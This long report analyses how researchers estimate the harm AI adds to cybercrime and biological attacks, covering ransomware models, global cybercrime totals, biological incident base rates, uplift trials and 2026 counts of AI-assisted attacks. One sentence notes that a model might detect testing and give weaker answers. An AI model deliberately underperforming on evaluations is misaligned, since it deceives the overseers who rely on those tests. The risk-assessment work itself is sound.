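The researchers estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. A ten-person gang would have enough staff for about 150, past victim numbers suggested 350, and a gang that needed one paid ransom a month would have to make 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the staffing estimate. However, the two higher figures assume a 10% chance of success. The finished model uses 6.4%, which would raise them to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the published range.

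The historical calculation also depends on whether an affiliate is one person or a whole gang. Several of the sources give victims per affiliate, and the researchers treated these as victims per person, although elsewhere they define an affiliate as a gang. If the rate applied to the gang, the calculation would give 35 attempts a year instead of 350. American court records fit the per-person reading better, since two individual LockBit affiliates each carried out at least four to six successful attacks a year.

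The model calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, including getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. The estimates for individual steps range from 50% to 90%. The researchers based them on the defences that small firms tend to have, not on measured success rates, because attackers and victims publish little about failed attacks. Small errors compound over nine steps, so if every estimate were five percentage points too low, the true chance of success would be 11.7%, nearly twice the model's figure.

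Most of the harm figures come from surveys by the security firm Sophos. The firm asked about each company's most significant ransomware attack, which probably makes the average too high. Its figures also change quickly. For example, the average recovery cost across companies of all sizes almost halved between the 2024 and 2025 surveys.

As a check, the researchers calculated the model's ransom income per criminal and multiplied it by an estimated 3,000 affiliate members worldwide. The result was $600 million, close to the $813 million in ransom payments that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis recorded for 2024. This is some evidence that the income per gang is realistic. It does not test whether there are ten such gangs, because the number of gangs cancels out of the calculation.

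### What a filter for common attacks leaves out

Choosing attacks that were common in the past makes it easier to find data, but it omits attacks that AI could make possible for the first time. For example, SaferAI's researchers excluded attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure because hobbyists generally can't carry them out today. If AI made such attacks possible, none of the nine scenarios would include the resulting harm.

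A proportional estimate doesn't work for kinds of attack that have never happened, because any multiple of zero is zero. If AI enabled 50 groups of hobbyists to each make ten attempts a year at sabotaging industrial sites, and 1% of the attempts succeeded at a cost of $20 million each, the harm would be $100 million a year, about as much as the whole small-business ransomware baseline. An analyst would have to estimate all of these numbers without any past rate to start from. The researchers recognise this and think entirely new kinds of attack need a different method.

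They did test a milder version of the problem by pairing small targets with large ones, to see whether AI would let the same attackers move on to better-defended victims. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. In the infrastructure pair, more attackers went after large sites, but successful attacks increased less there than at small sites.

The filter for expected uplift, by contrast, excluded attacks that AI would barely help, so the average effect across the nine scenarios is probably larger than AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

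Assessors can also start from a few extreme cases. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses WannaCry and NotPetya as its models. These two self-spreading programs damaged data around the world in 2017. According to the report, the main obstacle to building another is the need for a rare kind of exploit that spreads without anyone clicking on anything and gives the attacker extensive control over widely used software. The report combines the case studies with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters.

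Two cases can show how such a worm spreads and roughly how much damage it does, but little about how often to expect one. If two worms appear in a decade, the true average could be from about 0.2 to 7 per decade.

For some scenarios, even the extreme cases are too small to be good comparisons. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a report on cyberattacks that would black out about 100 million Americans for roughly a week. Such an event would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. Past grid attacks may show how intruders get in, but they can't give a base rate for an event of that size.

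### Is data from 2023 free of AI?

SaferAI's researchers wanted baselines for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They argue that their data is suitable because much of it covers the previous two to three years, before criminals widely adopted AI. As evidence, they note that in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5% of the tasks in BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities.

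These scores support the claim for technically difficult intrusions. They are weaker evidence for phishing, because a chatbot that can't find a security hole may still write a convincing email. The researchers found that current AI had its largest effect in the phishing scenario, partly because it could write personalised messages. Neither benchmark tests this kind of persuasion.

Many inputs to the ransomware baseline are also newer than you would expect from the argument. The recovery cost, the average ransom and the share of break-ins through security holes all rely on a 2025 survey. Some of the attackers in the surveyed incidents may already have had help from AI.

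Older data would avoid most of this problem, but the researchers caution that sources more than a year old may not reflect current conditions. For ransomware, there may be no period that is both recent enough and free of AI. The figures can change quickly. LockBit's affiliates, for example, received about $30,000 per ransom in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the group.

### What the experts and the simulated experts estimated

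To estimate uplift, SaferAI's researchers used expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine specialists' numerical estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to take part. The experts considered AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult hacking tasks, and estimated how each system would change each part of the small-business ransomware model. Each expert made about 50 estimates, giving a lowest and highest plausible value for each. They then discussed their reasons online and revised their answers.

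Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it.

The simulated experts also gave estimates for the small-business scenario. The table combines their most likely values and doesn't change the four steps that the researchers didn't ask about.

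| Small-business ransomware | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $950,000 |
| Expected harm per year | about $100m | about $245m | about $555m |

No single number changes dramatically between the first two columns, but together the changes make the harm about 2.4 times as large. The researchers' own simulation, which uses the full range for each number, gives a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year with late-2025 AI, so the uncertainty is much larger than the estimated effect.

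The two exceptions were ransomware against large firms and espionage by states, where harm appeared to fall. One reason given in the simulated experts' responses was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the baseline, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall seems to come from the method.

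The human experts expected much larger increases for small-business ransomware than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. There is no record of outcomes to show which group was closer.

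The nine human experts also disagreed with one another, again mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more when the AI was more capable. An expert far from the group's average has reason to be less certain, but not all of them gave wider ranges when they were further from it. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

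With so few people, one high estimate can dominate the average. If eight experts thought that AI would multiply harm by 1.5 and a ninth thought by 20, the mean would be about 3.6, more than double the other eight estimates. Something similar happened here, since fewer than a quarter of the simulated outcomes exceeded the mean of the human estimates.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. They consider comparisons more useful, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. Because the baseline is published, a reader who doubts the 40% figure for double extortion can replace it and recalculate.

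### How GovAI reached $500 billion

SaferAI's scenarios are too narrow to add up to a total for cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues, writing for GovAI in March 2026, tried to estimate that total directly. Existing estimates ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and security vendors had a commercial reason to publish high ones.

They collected 27 estimates of different parts of the problem, taking seven directly from the original sources and calculating the other 20 from the sources' data. The methods included victim surveys, complaint totals, payments into criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, reported earnings of scammers and economic models. Their own estimate is the sum of three components.

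| Component | Source | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | American academic survey, scaled to the world | $200bn |
| Businesses' direct losses and response costs | British government survey, scaled to the world | $200bn |
| Defence | Estimates of global spending on cybersecurity | $100bn |

The three sources measure different things, so they don't check one another, and an error in any component goes straight into the total.

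Scaling is one likely source of error, because each survey covers a single rich country and Lukosiute and colleagues scaled the results up largely in proportion to GDP. If British businesses lose twice as much to cybercrime relative to GDP as businesses elsewhere, the business component should be closer to $100 billion and the total closer to $400 billion. The researchers recommend collecting comparable data in more countries.

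Lukosiute and colleagues also show how sensitive a global figure based on FBI complaints would be to the assumed reporting rate. They multiplied the $16.6 billion reported for 2024 by ten, assuming that victims report 10% of losses, and then by 3.8, because the world economy is 3.8 times the size of America's, to get $631 billion. With a reporting rate of 90%, which they consider extreme, the result would be about $70 billion. Their own total has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, although they also describe it as a range of $200 billion to $550 billion.

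The total is also a poor baseline for some kinds of AI misuse because it leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and lost business, which are hard to value. An AI system that helped spies steal industrial designs could do serious harm without adding much to the costs that GovAI counted. The $500 billion total includes defence spending, which may not grow at the same rate as losses. If losses and response costs rose by 10% but defence spending stayed the same, the total would rise by $40 billion rather than $50 billion.

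### From a global total to a safety threshold

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used GovAI's $500 billion total to ask how widely a developer could release a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They divided the total among ten types of attack and gave each type a number of attempts, a chance of success and an average loss. For business email compromise, they assumed 2 million attempts a year, a 17% chance of success and a loss of $250,000 per success, which gives $85 billion a year.

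They then estimated how many attempts AI would add and how often the added attempts would succeed. In the same example, AI increases attempts by 15%, and 20% of the added attempts succeed, causing $15 billion in extra harm. The table groups the ten types by the attackers' skill.

| Attackers and typical attacks | Baseline harm | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill: phishing, simple malware | $120bn | $26.4bn |
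| Moderate skill: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140bn | $23.3bn |
| High skill: ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150bn | $18.0bn |
| Elite and state: supply chains, infrastructure | $90bn | $0.3bn |
| Total | $500bn | $67.9bn |

The calculation counts only the added attempts. If AI also raised the success rates of existing attackers in the first three groups to the same levels, the total would be about $164 billion instead of $68 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the extra harm from low-skill and moderate-skill attackers, the $68 billion total would fall to $43 billion.

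Anterola and colleagues chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. Their estimate of the harm AI adds therefore depends on both the total and how they divided it. In their model, AI increases phishing harm by 24% but hardly affects elite attacks. Moving $50 billion of the baseline from phishing to elite state attacks would cut the added harm by about $12 billion, even if the total and AI's capabilities stayed the same.

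Most of the added harm also doesn't depend on the ability that makes Mythos Preview unusual. Its success in the 32-step network exercise affects only the high-skill row, and a model that never completed it would still add about $50 billion in harm. Anterola and colleagues propose that any completion should trigger stronger safeguards, but they base that proposal on the jump from no completions to some, not on the dollar figures.

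They compare the added harm with $1 billion a year, an amount taken from California's threshold for a single incident. To keep the added harm below that amount, a developer would have to limit criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. This target depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Harm added by public release | Access that keeps added harm at $1bn |
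|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $13.6bn | 7.4% |
| $500bn | $67.9bn | 1.5% |
| $1,000bn | $135.8bn | 0.7% |

A safeguard that blocked 95% of criminal access would be good enough with the lowest baseline but not with the other two. Unrestricted public release would add more than $1 billion a year in losses even if the baseline were only the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI, in which case it would add about $2.3 billion. For access limited to vetted customers, the modeled increase is $0.32 billion, but this estimate relies on assumptions about vetting that nobody has yet measured.

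### Two estimates for the same type of crime

Both SaferAI and Anterola and colleagues include ransomware against small businesses, so their baselines show how much the choice of class can matter.

| Baseline for small-business ransomware | SaferAI | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 20% |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $550,000 |
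| Expected harm a year | about $100m | $55bn |

If AI raised harm by 10%, it would add about $10 million a year with SaferAI's baseline and $5.5 billion with the other baseline. Much of the gap arises because SaferAI's figure covers only ten gangs that use one method of entry and attack firms in one size range. Even if all 700 of its assumed affiliates attacked at the same rate and caused the same harm, total harm would be only about $7 billion a year, compared with $55 billion in the other baseline.

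Ransom payments suggest that the $55 billion is too high. It implies 100,000 successful attacks a year. At SaferAI's average of $165,000 per attack, victims would have paid $16.5 billion in ransoms, about 20 times what Chainalysis recorded worldwide in 2024. Chainalysis can miss payments to wallets it hasn't identified, and recovery costs could make up more of the harm than SaferAI assumed, but only a large error in one of these sources would close the gap. Anterola and colleagues worked backwards from the total, so this row isn't an independent estimate of ransomware.

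The two teams also get conflicting results when they use each other's kind of evidence. For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume that 60% of AI-enabled attempts succeed, the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed the network exercise. They also multiply most of SaferAI's step-by-step ransomware estimates together, which gives a success rate of 8.4%, and leave the conflict unresolved. Neither figure fits AI-enabled attacks on large companies well, because the exercise begins inside an undefended network and SaferAI's estimates describe people attacking small firms without AI. Using 8.4% would lower the estimate of total added harm from $68 billion to about $52 billion.

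### Google DeepMind's record of attempted AI use

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a reference class from attackers who had already tried to use AI. According to Murray and colleagues, the DeepMind team chose typical attack scenarios by drawing on more than 12,000 real-world cases from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. SaferAI used the resulting list of attack types, which includes phishing, malware and denial of service, as the starting point for its own methods.

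Rodriguez and colleagues then divided each attack into stages and asked experts to identify the bottlenecks, the stages that took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. They then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those stages. In a 100-hour attack, AI that halves the 40 hours spent finding a way in saves 20 hours, while fully automating a five-hour stage saves only five.

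This approach compares the cost of an attack with AI to the cost of the same attack without it, so it requires no estimate of how much cybercrime there is. It also applies to attacks that have been rare because they were expensive. But a lower cost doesn't by itself measure harm. A gang that saves 20 hours could use them to make 25% more attempts, or it could make the same number and work less.

The records cover attempts, so they include attackers whose use of AI achieved nothing, if someone detected them. That makes the records a better guide than successful attacks to what criminals want from AI. If many attackers ask for help with phishing and few with industrial control systems, evaluators know which abilities to test first. The pattern could also reflect what the models can currently do, since criminals may not ask for help they don't expect to get.

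Like AI providers' misuse logs, the 12,000 cases can't be used to calculate a base rate for attacks, because they don't show how many similar attacks happened without AI. If 500 attackers asked a chatbot for help with malware, the effect would depend heavily on whether there were 1,000 malware attackers in total or 100,000.

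## What can the short record of biological attacks support?

Analysts of biological attacks have a few dozen incidents at most, hardly any of them fatal, while analysts of cybercrime have millions. Researchers have still compiled several catalogues. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a casebook last revised in 2001, draws on a search of public sources for every alleged case of the twentieth century. The START consortium keeps a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by ideologically motivated non-state groups, and a newer one of purely criminal cases. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes both.

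| Catalogue | Period | All biological cases | Attacks and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1900–2000 | 269 alleged, 180 confirmed | 21 |
| START, ideological | 1990–2024 | about 132 | 28 |
| START, criminal | mostly 2014–2023 | about 29 | 9 |

START's Global Terrorism Database can't show how many people tried and gave up, because it counts only attacks that someone launched.

The base rate depends on which cases an analyst counts. Of the 180 cases that Carus confirmed, 137 were threats or hoaxes and 21 were uses. Terrorists were responsible for five of the uses, and only one of those five is known to have harmed anyone. Over the century, that works out to nearly two confirmed cases a year, one use every five years, one use by terrorists every twenty years, and one terrorist attack known to have harmed anyone in a hundred years. The 2017 paper *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*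 found published estimates ranging from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. It uses an estimate of about one a year, with at most tens of deaths.

Hoaxes can far outnumber all other incidents. According to *Toxic Terror* (Tucker, 2000), the FBI recorded one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998. The 1998 total alone exceeds the number of threats and hoaxes Carus confirmed for the whole century, so even the hoax count is far from complete. An analyst who included hoaxes in the base rate would have seen a sharp rise in bioterrorism in 1998, although the increase was mostly in pranks or threats.

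The apparent rise in cases in the catalogues is also unreliable. Carus dates 153 of the 180 confirmed cases to the 1990s and takes this as a sign of growing interest, but recent cases are easier to find. In an early version of the casebook, only three of 12 terrorist cases came from the 1990s, but after more research the count was 19 of 27. Adam Dolnik, a terrorism researcher, similarly warns about small numbers, noting that a reported doubling of nuclear incidents in 2001 amounted to two extra cases.

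Some attempts never become public. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, counts about eight public incidents involving one toxin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that the true rate of intended attacks was above ten a year, over 30 times higher. Other attempts come to light late, and START's researchers went back as far as 2000 to look for cases they had missed.

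### Three very different cases

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious cult in Oregon gave food poisoning to an estimated 751 people, hoping to keep residents from voting in a local election. About 45 people went to hospital and nobody died. The first official account appeared 13 years later.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale. Its members included scientists, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed people, but its biological attacks caused no known harm. Carus found no evidence that the cult had produced a biological agent.

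The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected at least a dozen more. The FBI's suspect was an anthrax researcher.

Averaging these three cases would be meaningless. The cases also give little guidance on what AI might add, because the Oregon cult made hundreds of people ill without AI and the suspected sender of the letters was already an expert. Only Aum clearly failed for technical reasons, and nobody can rerun its programme with a chatbot to see whether the outcome changes.

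With so few cases, a catalogue's start date can matter more than anything else in it. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 123 biological events in START's data for 1990 to 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. The Oregon poisonings alone made nearly 13 times as many people ill as were injured in all those events, but they are not included because they happened in 1984.

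Tin and colleagues calculate 0.15 deaths per biological attack, but their database includes plots that nobody carried out, so the average per actual attack must be higher. The total is 19 deaths in 31 years, or about 0.6 a year. If the future resembled this record, even a tenfold increase from AI would add fewer than six deaths a year. But concern about AI and biology is almost entirely about attacks much larger than any in the catalogues.

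### What 50 years without an attack can show

For these larger attacks the count is zero. But zero is a poor estimate of the true rate, because a rare event can easily fail to happen in 50 years. An analyst can instead ask how high the yearly chance of an attack, p, could be before 50 years without one became implausible. If the chance is the same every year and the years are independent:

chance of no attack in 50 years = (1 − p)^50

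If the probability of an attack is 5.8% a year, the chance of 50 years without one is 5%. At any higher rate, that chance is smaller, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 6% a year. Dividing three by the number of years, known as the "rule of three", gives approximately the same limit. Murray and colleagues also note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound.

To get a best guess rather than an upper bound, an analyst needs a prior, a starting belief about the rate that the data then updates. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians designed to be neutral. Here it has the same effect as adding a year of data containing half an attack, so the estimate is 0.5 / 51, or about 1% a year. A prior that treats every yearly chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives 1 / 52, or about 2%. Both numerators come entirely from the prior, because there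 are no attacks to count.

The result also depends on the definition of a qualifying attack. If a hospital stay counts as a serious injury, the Oregon poisonings fall just short of California's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. With a slightly lower threshold, the record would contain one qualifying attack in 50 years. The upper limit would rise from about 6% to 9%, and the Jeffreys estimate from 1% to 3%.

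The base rate of attacks can change over time, which makes the range of estimates much wider. Laboratory techniques have changed so much since the 1970s that an analyst might trust only the data from more recent years.

| Years without an attack | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 14% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 26% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 53% | 10% |

The last row covers roughly the time since ChatGPT came out. The figures are higher for shorter records because a shorter record rules out less, not because attacks have become more likely. An analyst can conclude almost nothing about the post-AI baseline from four years without an attack.

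Even the full 50-year record is too short to distinguish between the rates that matter in the debate about AI. The chance of seeing no attack in 50 years would be 86% if the yearly chance of an attack were 0.3%, and still 47% if it were 1.5%. Bringing the upper limit on the yearly chance down to 0.3% would take about a thousand years without an attack.

### Why have there been so few attacks?

One explanation is that hardly anyone wants to attack with biological agents, and that those who do face practical obstacles that better information wouldn't remove. The online course text *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* takes roughly this view. It says that few terrorists have considered biological agents and fewer still have seriously tried to develop them, and it rates the risk of a sophisticated attack with mass deaths as low. Aum failed even though it had money, scientists and the will to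 kill. Attackers also have easier options. Binder reports that plotters are known to have abandoned 32 of the plots in START's ideological database, and that at least 12 of those led to a plot with conventional weapons.

The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Carus found abundant evidence that some people wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the ability. If AI supplied the ability, the past rate of attacks would be a poor guide to the future. Intent may also depend on ability. Righetti suggests that someone who expects a weapon to take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to try than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance.

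The record can't settle how much risk AI adds, because the same rate of past attempts is consistent with very different numbers of capable people. If 100,000 people are able to attempt an attack and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying in a given year, we would expect one attempt per century. We would expect the same rate if only 1,000 people were able but each had a 1 in 100,000 chance. If AI gives another 100,000 people the ability, and they are as likely to try as those who already had it, the expected rate rises to two attempts per century in the first case and about one per year in the second.

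| | Able before AI | Share who try each year | Attempts before AI | Attempts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent is scarce | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 per century | 2 per century |
| Ability is scarce | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 per century | 101 per century |

Attempts double in the first world and rise about a hundredfold in the second, although the two had identical histories.

Even Aum's failure is ambiguous. It could mean that hands-on skill matters more than information, in which case a chatbot would have been little help. But a good adviser might have worked out what was going wrong. Righetti also reports the objection that many claims about the importance of hands-on skill rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory work has since become simpler.

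The past rate of attacks can't simply be carried forward, but it does make very high estimates of the risk before AI hard to defend. If the chance of a large attack had been 10% a year over the past 50 years, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 200.

### What assessors use instead of a base rate

Righetti estimated the risk from attackers working alone or in groups of up to five, counting only attacks that start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. No such attack has ever happened, so the model multiplies the number of people with the ability by the share who would try and the chance that the disease would spread.

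The share of people who would try an attack is the hardest part to estimate. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates by judging which past plotters might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could. The estimate based on publicly known plots by Americans to assassinate the US president was 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03, between the two, but nothing in the historical record shows that this is better than either.

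The resulting baseline is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then considered AI that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning. This raises the chance to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. The number of people able to carry out an attack grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only about sevenfold because Righetti assumes that most of the people added are less likely than specialists to attempt an attack.

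Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The baseline of 2,000 is more than 3,000 times the yearly average in START's data, so almost all of it comes from a kind of event that has never been observed. Six experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the report, and their own median estimates of the probability were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. These estimates are reassuring, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis, so they weren't an independent check.

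The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a larger survey on a broader question. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

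The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical abilities. According to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, these included matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. On these figures, AI with such abilities would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. But the experts had to estimate how a test result would affect real-world risk, with no past case of AI reaching that level. Both figures are opinions, and 50 years without such an epidemic are compatible with either.

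The survey's condition may also have been met already. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on a widely used virology troubleshooting test in April 2026, compared with roughly 22% for experts. If the condition has been met, the survey's higher estimate applies now and the 0.3% figure is a pre-AI baseline.

### Trials against an internet-only group

Uplift studies don't need a base rate, so several teams have run them for biology. Anterola and colleagues describe RAND's 2024 study as the closest biological counterpart to SaferAI's cyber work. In that study, some participants wrote attack plans with a language model and others with only the internet. The study found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. That result applies to the models of the time, and later models have done better.

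Anthropic's trials measured how much its models improved participants' scores for written laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, raised the scores by a factor of 1.82. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, just below the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. But the company judged Opus 4.6, from February 2026, slightly less helpful than its predecessor, with more critical errors. With Mythos Preview, in April, no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

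Anterola and colleagues caution against inferring a trend from these results. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise to 1.97 and the later dip could both be noise. A model might also have detected that it was being tested and given weaker answers than it could have.

A better protocol still has to work in a laboratory. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site tested this step more directly with a randomised trial of whether LLMs improve practical laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compared the results with predictions by biosecurity experts, virologists and general forecasters. The general forecasters were more accurate than either group of specialists. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance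 of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of an outbreak to double. This suggests that multiplying a baseline by a trial result can overstate the risk. Multiplying a 0.3% baseline by five would give 1.5%, whereas the forecasters' conversion gives 0.6%.

One reason for the gap is that an attack has several stages, and the hardest one limits the chance of success. If half of attackers get through a stage that depends on information, and 1% of those get through a practical stage, the overall chance of success is 0.5%. Perfect information could at most double that to 1%, but AI that raised the success rate at the practical stage from 1% to 10% would raise the overall chance tenfold, to 5%.

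Anterola and colleagues think AI already helps attackers most with information, while physical work and hands-on skill still hold them back. They expect these barriers to weaken as AI gets better at designing biological molecules and automating laboratory work. The barriers may also be weaker than they look if attackers have several ways to complete a difficult stage. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27%.

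### Why there is no biological dollar or death threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm that a model would add through cyberattacks, but they declined to fill in the same formula for biological attacks. They call the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks "effectively zero". Nobody has observed how often attackers complete every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate how likely an imaginary attacker would be to pass each stage, but there are no outcomes to check those estimates against.

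They conclude that the evidence is too thin for a quantitative floor, a minimum threshold that would oblige every developer to add safeguards. Estimates like Righetti's still show which assumptions most affect the estimated risk and how much reasonable people disagree. But a range from 0.02% to 1.4% is a weak basis for a binding rule, especially when the inputs to the estimates can't be tested.

Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future floor. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine the ranges. The floor might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success at the 90th percentile of the results, with the help concentrated in the practical stages. No one has published those estimates for biological attacks in a form that companies could share. The floor would also be designed for mass-casualty attacks, so an attack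 could kill far more people than California's threshold of 50 people and still be smaller than those the floor is meant to cover.

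## What does the 2026 record of AI-assisted cyberattacks show?

AI-assisted cyberattacks, unlike biological attacks, are now common enough to count. Many organisations counted them in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Published reports of attacks that used AI more than doubled, and some security firms had so much work in October that they turned victims away. But one insurer's losses fell in the first half of the year, and polls detected no rise in cyber incidents among American adults between June and September.

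### Published reports of attacks that used AI

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, gives the most direct count of attacks in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It draws on reports from AI providers, security firms, governments and the press, and listed 289 attacks as of 17 November 2026.

| Year | Attacks listed | AI only assisted people | AI carried out at least part of the attack |
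|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 |

At this pace 2026 would end with about 200 attacks, 2.5 times as many as 2025.

The compilers warn that their counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened. All five entries for February 2024, nearly a fifth of that year's total, come from OpenAI's disclosure of five state-backed groups that used ChatGPT. An attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive counts as one entry, as would an operation with hundreds of victims. The compilers class AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strongly inferred in 110 and suspected in 33. Only 57 of the attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers.

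As with the FBI's AI label, the count could rise only because people became better at recognising AI. The ledger can also miss a real increase, because attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no records with an AI provider.

Attacks in which AI only assisted people rose by 46% from 2025 to 2026, while those in which it did some of the attacking rose sixfold. Better recognition doesn't explain this shift as easily. Security firms may prefer to write about the second kind of attack, but the shift also fits AISI's exercises, in which no model completed the 32-step network attack until April 2026.

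The American security firm CrowdStrike uses a slightly different measure, the number of attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". It found 89% more of these attacks in 2025 than in 2024, according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026). Read literally, the measure includes every attack by a group that uses AI, even attacks carried out without it. A gang that carried out 100 attacks every year and began using AI in 2025 could add 100 to that year's count without attacking more often. CrowdStrike also found that attackers mostly used AI to improve their existing methods. One Russian espionage tool with a built-in language model was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware.

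In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

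Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activity is becoming riskier. The rising share of riskier accounts is evidence only for the second claim, because a share can rise while the number of attackers falls. The 832 accounts are also a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques. This selection alone could explain the rise only if riskier accounts' chance of entering the sample, relative to that of low-risk accounts, had grown by a factor of about 2.5. That would be a large change, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

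Most of these attackers used Claude for preparation. Two thirds asked for help writing malware, and only 54 of the 832 used the model to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The log contains no count of victims, so it can't show how many of these projects led to a successful attack.

### The October surge

Firms that investigate break-ins report the steepest increases. Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and Claims Journal published the results in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported sharp rises in breaches, and many put the increase between 30% and 100%. Seven gave a figure for the change from October 2025.

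| Firm | Incidents in October 2026, compared with October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled |
| Kroll | +72% |
| LevelBlue | +60% |
| Rapid7 | +41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | +27% |
| Sophos | Flat |
| Huntress | Flat |

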